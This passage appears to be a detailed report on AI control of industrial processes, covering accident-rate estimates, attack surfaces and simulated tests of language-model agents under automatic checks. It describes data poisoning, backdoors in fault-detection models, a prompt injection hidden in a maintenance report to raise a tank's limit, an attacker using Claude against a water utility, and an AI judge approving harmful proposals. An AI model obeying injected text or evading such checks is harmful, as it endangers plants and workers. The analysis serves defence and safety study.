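- *h* be the upsets per year that the operator causes
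- *a* be the upsets per year that the AI causes
- *o* be the upsets per year from everything else, such as worn pumps and power cuts
- *q* be the chance that the operator misses an upset
- *s* be the chance that the safety system fails to stop it

This illustration uses *h* = 0.5, *a* = 0.05, *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01. The values of *q* and *s* are the usual credits for an operator and a SIL 2 system, while *h* and *a* are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that operators do not catch their own errors and that the layers fail independently.

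| Who runs the process | Accidents per year | If *o* = 0.2 | If *o* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | (*h* + *oq*)*s* | 0.0052 | 0.006 |
| AI alone | (*a* + *o*)*s* | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| AI with an operator watching | (*a* + *o*)*qs* | 0.00025 | 0.00105 |

If other causes produce an upset only once in five years, AI alone halves the accident rate. If they produce one every year, AI alone nearly doubles it, because nobody is there to catch upsets caused by pumps and power cuts. The accident rates with and without an operator are equal when *o* = (*h* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *q*), which is 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. On these figures, removing the operator lowers the accident rate only at a plant where other causes produce an upset less than once every two years.

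An AI with an operator watching has the fewest accidents in both cases. When *o* = 1, it has about one in 950 years, compared with one in 167 under operator control. But a watching operator may lose practice or stop paying attention, and miss more than one upset in ten. The advantage over operator control disappears when (*a* + *o*) × *q* reaches 0.6, the number of upsets a year that would get past an operator who still runs the plant and misses one in ten. That happens at *q* = 0.6 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.57, so the watching operator could miss half of all upsets and the plant would still have fewer accidents than under operator control.

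### When the answer changes

The case for AI alone relies heavily on the assumption that operators don't catch their own errors, which follows a rule in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Bridges and Clark explain that when someone makes the mistake that starts an accident, nobody in the same workgroup, including the supervisor, can count as a protection layer against it, because colleagues trust one another too much. They allow exceptions, for example when a repeated alarm gives the person another chance to correct the mistake in time.

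The rule is sensible for designing safeguards because it is cautious, but it biases this comparison in favour of the AI. If the Oldsmar incident was a typing error, the operator who made it also corrected it within minutes. With *o* = 0.2, AI alone is safer than operator control only if operators miss more than 46% of their own upsets. THERP estimates that a second operator who depends heavily on the first fails about half the time. At that rate, AI alone and operator control are nearly tied. An AI watched by an operator has a more robust advantage. Even if operators caught nine in ten of their own upsets, operator control would lead to 0.0007 accidents a year, compared with 0.00025 for a watched AI.

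Many human errors also happen outside routine operation. Bridges and Clark estimate that less than a quarter of the human errors that start major accidents occur in normal operation, and that about 65% of major accidents in chemical and similar plants happen during startup and online maintenance. If the AI removes only a quarter of the operator's 0.5 upsets a year, because people still start up and maintain the plant, the other 0.375 will happen whether the AI or an operator runs the process day to day. With *o* = 0.2, AI alone would then lead to 0.00625 accidents a year, more than the 0.0052 under operator control. A watched AI would lead to 0.004, which cuts the operator's rate by less than a quarter instead of by a factor of 20. Automation may be able to remove a larger share of minor upsets, since most small leaks happen during normal operation.

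The safety system's shutdowns carry risks of their own, because somebody has to restart the plant afterwards. With *o* = 1, AI alone would make the safety system shut the plant down about once a year, compared with 0.6 times under operator control and 0.1 times with an operator watching. Bridges and Clark report that operators made seven errors in 17 startups of four processes at one company, and that four of those errors could have led to an accident. If that rate were typical, a yearly shutdown would bring a dangerous startup error about every four years. Operators can prevent some shutdowns because they can recognise a false alarm, as *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time (2017)* points out.

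The AI's own failure rate is the least certain input. IEC (2003), the international standards body, does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. That comes to about 0.09 a year, so *a* = 0.05 assumes a lower failure rate than the standard permits. Kenexis says this limit is probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, and that claiming a better figure turns an ordinary controller into a safety-critical one. Using 0.09 would raise the accident rate for AI alone only from 0.0025 to 0.0029 when *o* = 0.2.

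A much higher rate would matter, and experience so far does not rule one out. With *o* = 0.2, AI alone is better than operator control only if *a* is below 0.32. ENEOS has reported more than four years without problems from its model, but four years without an upset on one column are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75 upsets a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.32 would take more than nine years without an upset.

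### If AI also handles the upsets

Alhazmi's experiment challenges the calculation's assumption that AI alone cannot deal with upsets from other causes. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare control methods. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. In 15 of the 39 runs, the plant's basic controls let the reactor pressure rise until the plant shut down. When Claude Sonnet-5, a language model from Anthropic, supervised the same controls, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs.

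The model could change setpoints within approved ranges, switch on protective functions that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits, and tested setpoint changes and reconfigurations in a simulation before they took effect. No person approved the proposals. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend a similar arrangement because they consider language models too unpredictable to control equipment directly. In their design, an automatic check accepts or rejects each proposal, and a conventional fallback takes over after repeated rejections.

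If the AI misses one in ten upsets from other causes, as an operator with enough time would, then with *o* = 1 the accident rate for AI alone is (0.05 + 1 × 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.0015, a quarter of the rate under operator control. Fifteen successes in 15 tries do not prove that the AI is this good, since a system that missed 18% of upsets would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 15 times in a row. But even at 18%, the accident rate would be 0.0023, well below 0.006. The AI would have to miss more than 55% of upsets before operator control became safer.

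This is the strongest version of the argument for removing people, and it depends on how well the simulation represents a real plant. The 15 dangerous runs came from only five scenarios, and Alhazmi chose scenarios in which a well-designed controller could recover. Nobody put human operators through the same runs, so the experiment does not show that the AI is better than they are. An advanced controller that experts designed for this plant also succeeded in all 39 runs, without a language model. A simple table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as often, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the language model identified it in all 15.

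With less time to reason, the same model mistook a change in the feed's composition for a sticking valve. It kept adjusting setpoints until a vessel overfilled and the plant shut down, even though every action had passed the automatic check.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

Even without an attacker, the layers may not fail independently. The IEC requires designers to consider whether a single cause, such as a defect in a type of sensor that both use, could disable the control system and the safety system together.

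An attacker can do the same on purpose. O'Brien (2023) warns in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* that one attack can compromise several automatic safeguards at once, and exida's *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack* adds that the attacker may need only a single point of entry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* how attackers could also use machine learning to falsify data and hide an attack from operators, or to trigger so many false alarms that operators stop reacting to them.

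An attacker can therefore raise *q* and *s* in the formula at the same time. An accidental upset gets past both a watching operator and the safety system once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), but an attacker who feeds the operator false readings and controls the safety system gets past both every time.

Even rare attacks of this kind could cause most of the accidents. If one succeeded every hundred years under each arrangement, it would add 0.01 accidents a year. With *o* = 1, operator control would then have 0.016 accidents a year and a watched AI about 0.011, so the operator-run plant would have about one and a half times as many accidents instead of almost six times as many. Nobody can estimate the true frequency of successful attacks well, and it probably isn't the same for all three arrangements. If automation did leave attackers fewer logins to steal, it would lower that frequency,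 and at a plant that attackers target, that reduction could matter more than all 70 of the column's yearly slips.

Later editions of IEC 61511 require plants to assess deliberate attacks on their safety systems, as Kenexis explains. Remote attackers can't reach some layers of protection, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high and has no network connection.

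## What new points of attack does AI control add?

Automation may leave attackers fewer operator logins to steal, but the AI that takes over the operators' work needs data, training, updates and a way to send commands, and an attacker can interfere with any of these. Thermos (2026, *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*) points out that a plant can then be harmed even when nobody has broken into a controller. Thermos wrote the article for Palindrome Technologies, a security company with a commercial reason to stress the danger, but we can see how it could happen even in a small plant.

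### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose the factory uses an AI controller to manage its water tank. A supplier trained the controller on two years of the factory's records and runs it from a cloud service. Every few minutes, the controller reads the tank's level and other measurements, forecasts how much water the factory will draw, and sends the PLC a new setpoint.

A false level reading would mislead the old three-term formula too, but the AI controller also reads flows, temperatures and production schedules, so an attacker has more inputs to falsify. CSET describes a more elaborate version, in which attackers train their own model on the plant's data and use it to generate fake readings that lead the control system to damage the equipment or the product.

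Most of the evidence for such attacks assumes a well-informed attacker. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) reviews published attacks on AI-controlled traffic lights, which also turn sensor readings into commands. Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's internal workings, a complete picture of the traffic or many cooperating vehicles. The paper describes a single participant who sees only one approach road as more realistic, and says no known earlier study covers that case. The published results are therefore a better guide to what an insider or an intruder with a copy of the model could do than to what a stranger could do.

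The readings then go into the historian, the database that stores a plant's past measurements. Plants had historians long before AI, but an intruder who copies one learns how the process behaves, and attackers often lack that knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations that Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the damage depended on whether the attacker understood it. One piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants could spread by USB drive, but its developers had never finished the part that would open a valve.

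AI projects tend to pool operational data. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central store of this data helps attackers plan more targeted attacks, and that a model trained on process measurements may retain traces of them. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that state-backed and criminal groups are already copying configuration files and alarm data to learn how to disrupt physical processes. Lee runs Dragos, which sells the monitoring the article recommends.

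### Poisoned data and altered models

An intruder may be able to disrupt a plant without touching it, by altering the stored data a model learns from so that the model later behaves badly. This is called data poisoning. If someone changed the tank's records so that each valve opening appeared to add less water than it does, a controller designed from those records would open the valve too far whenever the level dropped. The level would overshoot, the controller would cut the flow too sharply, and the level would swing up and down instead of settling.

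In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved that, in their setting, an attacker who alters the stored measurements can ensure that any controller designed to be stable on the false data will be unstable on the real plant. The attacker needs to know neither the plant's equations nor the engineers' design method. Digge and colleagues add that engineers who design a controller directly from data skip building a model of the plant, a step where they would naturally have a chance to notice inconsistent data.

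The proof covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and the team tested it only in simulation. It also assumes that nobody tries out the controller before installing it. Operators who reviewed the AI's recommendations first, as at ENEOS, would probably notice a controller that made the level swing.

A trial period is less useful against a backdoor, a hidden response that a model learns from poisoned data. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in models that detect faults in electrical networks, and the attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned. At that rate, an attacker would have to alter about 105,000 of the 1.05 million records in two years of tank readings taken once a minute.

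Smaller amounts of poisoned data can also do harm, though the effect varies widely. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 programs that learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. They contaminated between 1% and 10% of the training records, which came from a water-treatment testbed. Mixing attack records in with the normal ones did the most harm, especially to programs that judge a reading by its distance from similar readings. Several simpler methods held up fairly well, and random noise had little effect. A program's score on clean data did not predict how well it would resist contamination, so a plant can't rely on a good acceptance test. These programs raise alarms rather than control the process, so poisoning could weaken a safeguard as well as the AI that runs the process.

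Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who can replace the file can replace the controller. An engineer can compare the three constants in the old formula with a written record, but nobody can check a large model by reading its numbers. A digital signature would reveal changes made to the file after the supplier approved it, but not poisoning that happened earlier, because the supplier would have signed the poisoned model.

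The supplier also sends updates. In the 2026 SANS survey on AI threats, 30% of respondents named a compromised supply chain as a way in, up from 21% a year earlier, and 24% named removable media, such as USB drives and engineering laptops, up from 15% (Help Net Security). Neither figure is specific to AI, but suppliers have more reasons to connect to an AI controller that needs regular retraining. Lee thinks pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI is also reducing scrutiny of new vendors.

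The last step is the connection that carries the AI's commands to the controllers. According to Help Net Security, most AI deployments that can write to control systems do so through the cloud. An attacker who took over that connection could send a setpoint that the equipment can't withstand, or force a shutdown by changing the setpoint faster than the process can follow. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) lists a marketing director from the security company OPSWAT as a co-presenter of the survey, so the survey has a commercial side.

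### Prompt injection

Unlike purely numerical controllers, AI agents built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that this attack works because a language model cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted text. In a direct attack, the attacker types instructions into the system. An indirect attack hides them in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved record.

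If the tank had an agent that read maintenance reports, a contractor's report could contain a sentence telling the agent to raise the maximum level. An operator would probably find that sentence odd and phone someone, but an agent might treat it as part of its task. The injected text can change which tool the agent uses and what values it enters. A controller that reads only numbers can't be attacked this way, although false numbers can still make it act wrongly.

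An automatic check between the agent and the plant, like the one in Alhazmi's experiment, limits the damage because the agent can only take actions engineers have permitted. But the check did not catch the model's wrong diagnosis of a fault, and an attacker could try to cause the same kind of mistake.

### Does the attack surface shrink or move?

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could influence it, including its people. Automating routine adjustments reduces the exposure of some of these points and makes others more valuable to attackers.

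| Point of attack | Plant run by operators | Plant run by an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operator logins | Can change setpoints | View-only, or able to override the AI |
| Engineer logins | Can rewrite controllers | Can also change the AI's goals and limits |
| Sensor readings | Can mislead controllers and operators | Can also mislead the AI, which may act before anyone looks |
| Stored data | Show how the process behaves | Also shape the next version of the AI |
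| Vendor updates | Change the control software | Also change the model |
| Cloud link | Absent, or used for reports | May carry commands |

By a rough calculation, AI control would reduce the risk from stolen logins if operators could override the AI with a physical switch in the control room, but increase it if they had to override it by login. Suppose 20 operators and 5 engineers have logins that can change the process, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of obtaining each login. The chance of the attacker obtaining at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With a physical switch, the operators' logins can be made view-only. Adding one login for the AI and six for staff at the vendor and the cloud provider then leaves 12 that can change the process, and the chance falls to 11%. If the operators instead keep logins that can override the AI, there are 32, and the chance rises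 to 28%.

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that every login is equally dangerous. An operator's login may let someone move a setpoint only within a fixed range, while an engineer's can let them change the range. A vendor's login may work at many sites. If one vendor serves 50 water works, someone with a single stolen login could reach all 50 at once. Sharing a vendor doesn't make any one water works more likely to have its vendor login stolen, but a theft could leave neighbours that could normally help each other in trouble on the same day.

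Attackers can also deceive the people who configure the AI. A caller with a cloned voice who could once have persuaded an operator to change a setpoint can instead try the engineer who sets the AI's limits, or the vendor's support desk. The change can still help, since five engineers are easier to train and watch than 20 operators on rotating shifts, but a plant has less control over its vendor's staff than over its own.

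### Can existing network zones contain the AI?

Many practitioners think they already know how to contain these risks. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, plants group their equipment into zones and define the channels, called conduits, through which zones may communicate. Scott Reynolds, past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), told Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants that follow these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless someone has allowed it to. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation argued in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity.

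The argument works well for an AI that only reads. The joint guidance recommends that the plant push data out to the AI instead of giving it a standing connection into the plant. The tank's level readings would leave through a one-way channel, and the AI's forecasts would appear on a screen in the office. An attacker who took over the AI could study the tank but couldn't move the valve. The attacker could still try to mislead an operator with bad advice, but the operator could compare it with the real level.

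An AI that sets a valve from outside the control zone needs a conduit into that zone for its setpoints. If the model is poisoned, its harmful setpoints will pass through the same conduit, because zoning controls which systems can communicate but not whether their commands are safe. An AI kept inside the zone can still be attacked through the readings it acts on and the updates brought in from outside. Thermos treats IEC 62443 as the foundation but argues that plants also need to test how an AI behaves with corrupted data, manipulated inputs and compromised updates.

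Plants can add checks on the commands themselves. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast a value can change, flagging anything unusual and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. If the tank's PLC accepted only setpoints between 2 and 3.5 metres, an attacker who controlled the AI could waste water or leave the factory short of it, but could not make the tank overflow. The check has to run on equipment that the AI cannot reconfigure, and someone with an engineer's login could still widen the range.

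Reynolds's argument also depends on plants following the standards. The SANS Institute reports that intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at sites with sound network architecture, which supports his view, but it also reports that weak segmentation and overexposed equipment remain widespread. A particular problem is that the owners of a quarter of operational AI deployments don't know whether the system can write to controllers, so they can't tell whether read-only protection is enough.

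### Attackers who use AI

Attackers can also use AI to find a way into a plant, whether or not the plant itself uses AI. The best-documented case is from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the part of the campaign that hit Monterrey's water and drainage utility, based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the AI wrote.

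The attacker had no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that links the business systems to the plant's monitoring and control systems. It identified the server as a valuable target, researched the vendor's documentation and tried large numbers of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the plant's control systems.

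Dragos concludes that the AI contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment. It sped up the attack and identified what the server was for, which the attacker did not understand. An AI controller that takes data from a plant and returns commands would need much the same kind of link between networks. An ordinary defense, passwords that resisted guessing, protected the utility.

Results from other tests are mixed on how much skill an attacker still needs. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an existing attack to a different PLC, but only with a lot of expert help. In laboratory tests that the consulting company Booz Allen reported in October 2026, one AI model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a mock factory's network to its control zone (Help Net Security's *Frontier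 AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026)). Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that Booz Allen chose the goals and the environment, and that people approved every exploit and physical action.

### What faster attacks mean for human approval

Security teams often work much more slowly than that. In an earlier Booz Allen simulation of an office network, a conventional team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while the automated attacker took over the network in six (Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*). Booz Allen sells the product behind the simulation, but an independent survey also found slow responses. Respondents to the 2025 SANS survey contained only 55% of incidents within 48 hours (SANS Institute).

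This is a good argument for automating some defensive actions. Booz Allen recommends that companies approve certain responses in advance, such as isolating a compromised computer or revoking suspicious access, and let software carry them out within set limits (ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*). In a plant, cutting the tank's cloud link is harmless if the PLC keeps holding its last setpoint, but disconnecting a controller during a chemical reaction could cause the accident that the defenders wanted to prevent. Attackers could also trigger false alarms to make the software disconnect equipment.

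Faster attacks are a much weaker argument for letting an AI change the process without approval. If an operator needs ten minutes to approve a new setpoint, an attacker who has corrupted the AI also has to wait ten minutes, and the operator may refuse. An attacker who can send commands straight to the controller bypasses the approval step, so removing that step would not help the defenders.

The physical process also limits how quickly an attack can cause harm. If the inlet valve is wide open and the water rises 2 centimetres a minute, the tank takes 50 minutes to go from 3 metres to 4. Someone with a gauge that the attacker can't falsify has that long to notice and close a hand valve. With a compressor or a power grid, there may be only seconds to respond, so the defence has to be automatic.

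### Gartner's forecast

The research company Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The forecast concerns mistakes, such as a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point, rather than attacks. It is an analyst's judgement about a plausible event, and Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method. Its example, an AI that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off part of a power grid, is hypothetical.

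Neither Gartner nor the accounts from Dragos and Help Net Security identify a confirmed case of AI shutting down a country's infrastructure, by mistake or in an attack. In the six months to October 2026, attackers physically disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. Gartner recommends guarding against the shutdown it predicts with an override that only authorised operators can use, so a plant would still need operators who can recognise when to use it.

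## Can AI and automatic checks cope when equipment or sensors fail?

In simulations, AI agents have kept plants running through many equipment faults that would otherwise have shut them down. They did much worse when a sensor gradually became inaccurate. Automatic checks can block some of an agent's harmful commands, but they often rely on the same sensors as the agent, so both can miss a false reading.

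### Why faults are hard for a trained model

Plants run normally most of the time, so most training data shows normal operation. Two years of records from the water tank might not include a burst pipe. If the pipe to the factory burst, the level would fall just as it does when the factory draws a lot of water, and an AI controller trained on those records would open the refill valve and send more water into the leak. Developers can add simulated faults to the training data, but only the faults they think of.

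A slowly drifting sensor is harder to spot than a dead one. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads a further 5 cm too low each week. The controller lets in more water until the reading returns to 3 metres. After ten weeks the water stands at 3.5 metres, but the database shows a steady 3. Each reading looks plausible because the controller keeps correcting for the fault. Someone could still find it by comparing flows, since more water has entered the tank than left it while the reading stayed the same.

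Plants also change. If the factory adds a night shift, an AI that learned to expect little demand after 10 p.m. may let the tank run low every evening, even though nothing has broken. The model's training no longer matches the plant, which engineers call model drift. They usually fix it by retraining the model on recent data. But if the real problem is a drifting sensor, retraining teaches the model to treat false readings as normal. Both problems can make the AI's forecasts gradually stop matching the readings, so an engineer has to find the cause before retraining.

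Vyas and colleagues warn that a language-model agent can change even when the plant does not, because suppliers may alter cloud-hosted models without notice. They recommend recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The plant description that the agent works from can also go out of date. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* lists dependence on precise digital representations and a continued need for people in safety-critical conditions among the main limitations of such systems.

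### The timber kiln at RISE

RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents would notice a drifting sensor. Joakim Eriksson of RISE built a simulated sawmill in which agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. The kiln's moisture sensor then gradually began to give false readings. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

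The magazine does not name the models or give the number of runs or the size of the drift, so the result shows that several agents can miss this kind of fault, but not how often they would. Eriksson's explanation was that an agent's tools limit how well it can perform, because it sees only what they show it, and how much harm it can do, because it can act only through them.

RISE is working on giving agents more context about each measurement, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. This context would help an agent recognise a reading that makes no sense for its location. It would help less with a slow drift, which can stay within the reasonable range until the timber is ruined.

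A second kind of measurement would be a better defence. RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln* describes a separate project that used a thermal camera to measure moisture in stacks of timber. A fault in an ordinary moisture sensor would not affect the camera, so a growing gap between the two measurements would show that one of them was wrong.

The kiln test is part of a larger project called OTTO, which has 11.8 million Swedish kronor in funding and runs until April 2029. Vinnova, the funding agency, says in its project description, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), that the project will include trials in real industrial environments.

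### How automatic checks work

As in Alhazmi's experiment, most designs for AI agents in plants let conventional software reject the agent's proposals. The simplest check is a hard limit, such as the range of 2 to 3.5 metres for the tank's setpoint. This limit would reject 3.8 metres whatever the agent's reasons, but it would accept 3.4 metres even when that was a bad choice.

A rule-based validator compares the proposal with a written description of the plant. It can check that the named valve exists, that the plant can move from its current operating mode to the proposed one, and that the valves and pumps match that mode. This catches equipment that a language model has invented, a well-known weakness of these models. Vyas and colleagues point out that such checks take very little computation, so the agent can try many times. But the rules do not include the physics of the process. A new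 temperature setpoint can obey every rule even when the cooling system is already at full capacity and can't reach it.

A simulation can catch that mistake. The software tests the proposed action on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant kept up to date with live data, by running the model forward from the plant's current state. This takes much longer than checking rules, so the agent gets fewer attempts. For slow changes, the software can also keep comparing the real plant with the prediction after the action starts.

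When a check rejects a proposal, it sends the agent the reason. Vyas and colleagues say agents find an acceptable action much faster if the feedback names the limit, the valve or pump involved, and the size of the violation. After a fixed number of rejections, the conventional fallback takes over.

*From Detection to Action*, by researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, applies this arrangement to two simulated processes. In a batch mixing unit, a fault can block the normal sequence of steps, and the agents have to find another route to a safe state. In a stirred-tank reactor, they have to choose new setpoints. Two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, produced valid recovery plans fast enough for both processes. The researchers advise against using language models where a simple table of rules already covers the faults or the process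 needs a response within milliseconds.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Another kind of check monitors the plant itself instead of the AI's proposals. If the process gets too close to a dangerous state, a monitor takes control away from the AI and gives it to a simple controller that engineers understand and have tested thoroughly. This design is called run-time assurance, and one version, the simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. Engineers can use it without proving that the AI is safe, as long as they show that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller can recover from whatever state the AI leaves the plant in.

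The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the tank's water rises 2 cm a minute with the refill valve wide open, the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the valve takes four minutes to close. The water could rise 2 cm before the monitor reacts and up to 8 cm more while the valve closes. The monitor has to switch at 3.9 metres or lower to keep the water below 4 metres, where the safety system shuts the pipe. A lower switching point leaves more margin but interrupts the AI more often, sometimes when the AI would have recovered by itself.

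If the switch comes too late, the safety instrumented system remains as the last automatic layer.

### Twenty faults in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several of these checks on the same set of faults in a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and separates the two in a distillation column. The model has 113 variables, eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps with one pump in each pair on standby, and 11 safety functions, six of which stop the whole plant.

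An AI agent replaced the supervising operator. It could change setpoints within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, or use auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It could not move valves directly, change the safety limits, or bypass the safety functions.

The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults each, including stopped pumps, a leak, a loss of cooling and a false pressure reading. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The time available before a stop varied a lot. The plant stopped about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, but took about three hours to stop with a false pressure reading.

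Statistical software first detected a problem. A diagnosis step then ranked the possible faults, and the agent proposed up to three commands. The diagnosis step ranked a real fault first in 14 or 15 of the 20 scenarios, depending on the method, and always had one in its top three. Many errors came from faults that look similar early on, such as a restricted gas vent and a false pressure reading.

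The team tried five ways of checking the agent's proposals:

- *No check* beyond confirming that the plant's software could carry out the command.
- *AI judge*: a second call to the same language model, which approved or rejected the proposal.
- *Simulation*: a 30-minute run on a digital twin, which compared the proposal with doing nothing.
- *Rules*: a fixed series of tests on whether the agent had cited real evidence, named the hazard, had the authority to act and followed the procedure.
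- *Rules and simulation* together.

| Model | No check | AI judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, acting as often as every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, acting on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, acting on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

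The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Every agent did better than no agent, even without a check. But for the three larger models that acted only on new events, the choice of check made almost no difference, with 20 or 21 stops in 60 runs under each method and with no check.

Checks helped more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, because without a check it had more chances to do harm. In one scenario with a failing gas vent, it kept cutting the feed rate and changing the pressure setpoint until the rest of the plant lost its balance. The plant stopped at minute 237, after the original fault had ended. At this five-minute interval, simulation checks and rule checks each cut the number of stops from nine to five.

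Llama, the smallest model, improved most with the rules, which seem to have helped it act rather than blocked bad actions. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, it needed to start the standby pump. It did nothing in any of them without a check, but with the rules it started the pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that having to fill in a structured record may have guided the model to a usable command, although they did not test this separately.

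Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

### What this does to the accident estimate

These results are less favourable to AI than Alhazmi's, in which a language model kept a different simulated plant within its limits in all 39 runs. In these tests, the plant stopped 5 to 8 times with each of the three larger models when they had a check and acted on new events. If all of these stops were among the 18 scenarios in which the plant stops without help, the agents failed to prevent a stop in 28% to 44% of those scenarios.

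Under the assumptions of the earlier accident calculation, with one upset a year from other causes, AI alone would then have 0.0033 to 0.0049 accidents a year, compared with 0.006 under operator control. AI alone would still be safer, but by a much smaller margin. Llama without a check missed 13 of 18, which would give 0.0077 accidents a year and make operator control safer.

The comparison is rough. Half of the scenarios combine two or three faults, which is probably much harder than a typical year at a plant, and four of them involve a loss of cooling that no single permitted action could fix. An operator limited to the same commands would also struggle with those. All four models are also small, and far stronger ones now exist. On the other hand, the digital twin had perfect information about the simulated plant, which no twin of a real plant would have.

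### One bad command, step by step

In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid at the top of the column starts to leak. GPT-5 nano, acting without a check, lowered the drum's level setpoint. This made the level controller draw more liquid out of the leaking drum, and the plant stopped at about minute 23 of the simulation. With no agent, it would have run until about minute 46.

Hard limits did not prevent this, because the new setpoint was within the permitted range. Lowering a level is a normal operator action.

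The rules might not have prevented it either. For a setpoint change, they require relevant evidence and confirmation that the controller is in automatic mode and its measurement is sound. An agent could meet these requirements and still move the setpoint the wrong way, because none of them involves predicting the command's effect.

A 30-minute simulation started two minutes after the leak began would run to minute 42. It would show the drum running low under the new setpoint but not if the agent did nothing, so the check would reject the command. When the researchers used this check, the system instead cut the feed rate and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, so the liquid lasted until the leak ended on schedule.

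An agent whose proposal was refused could try again, up to four proposals in all. If none passed, the rules and the AI judge left the plant unchanged, which is safe only when the plant needs no intervention. The simulation could instead use the best partial remedy it had found, as long as that remedy was better than doing nothing. This fallback mattered a great deal, since the simulation accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes.

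In the run without a check, the safety system shut off the feed, heating and pumps when the drum reached its minimum level. The agent's mistake caused a shutdown but did not damage the equipment.

### An AI judge or fixed rules?

The AI judge gave the least protection of the methods tested. Across all five rows of the table, there were 46 stops in 100 runs with the judge, compared with 43 without a check and 32 with the rules. The judge had written criteria, including whether the command would push the process towards a safety limit, but according to Vyas and Mercangöz, it approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped.

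One likely reason is that the judge was the same model as the agent, so if both misunderstood the process in the same way, the judge would agree with the agent. In further trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid from the drum back into the column while the drum was draining, even though they had information about its level. Giving them an operating manual and more explanation of the process did not consistently help. A stronger or different model might be a better judge, but the main experiment did not test one.

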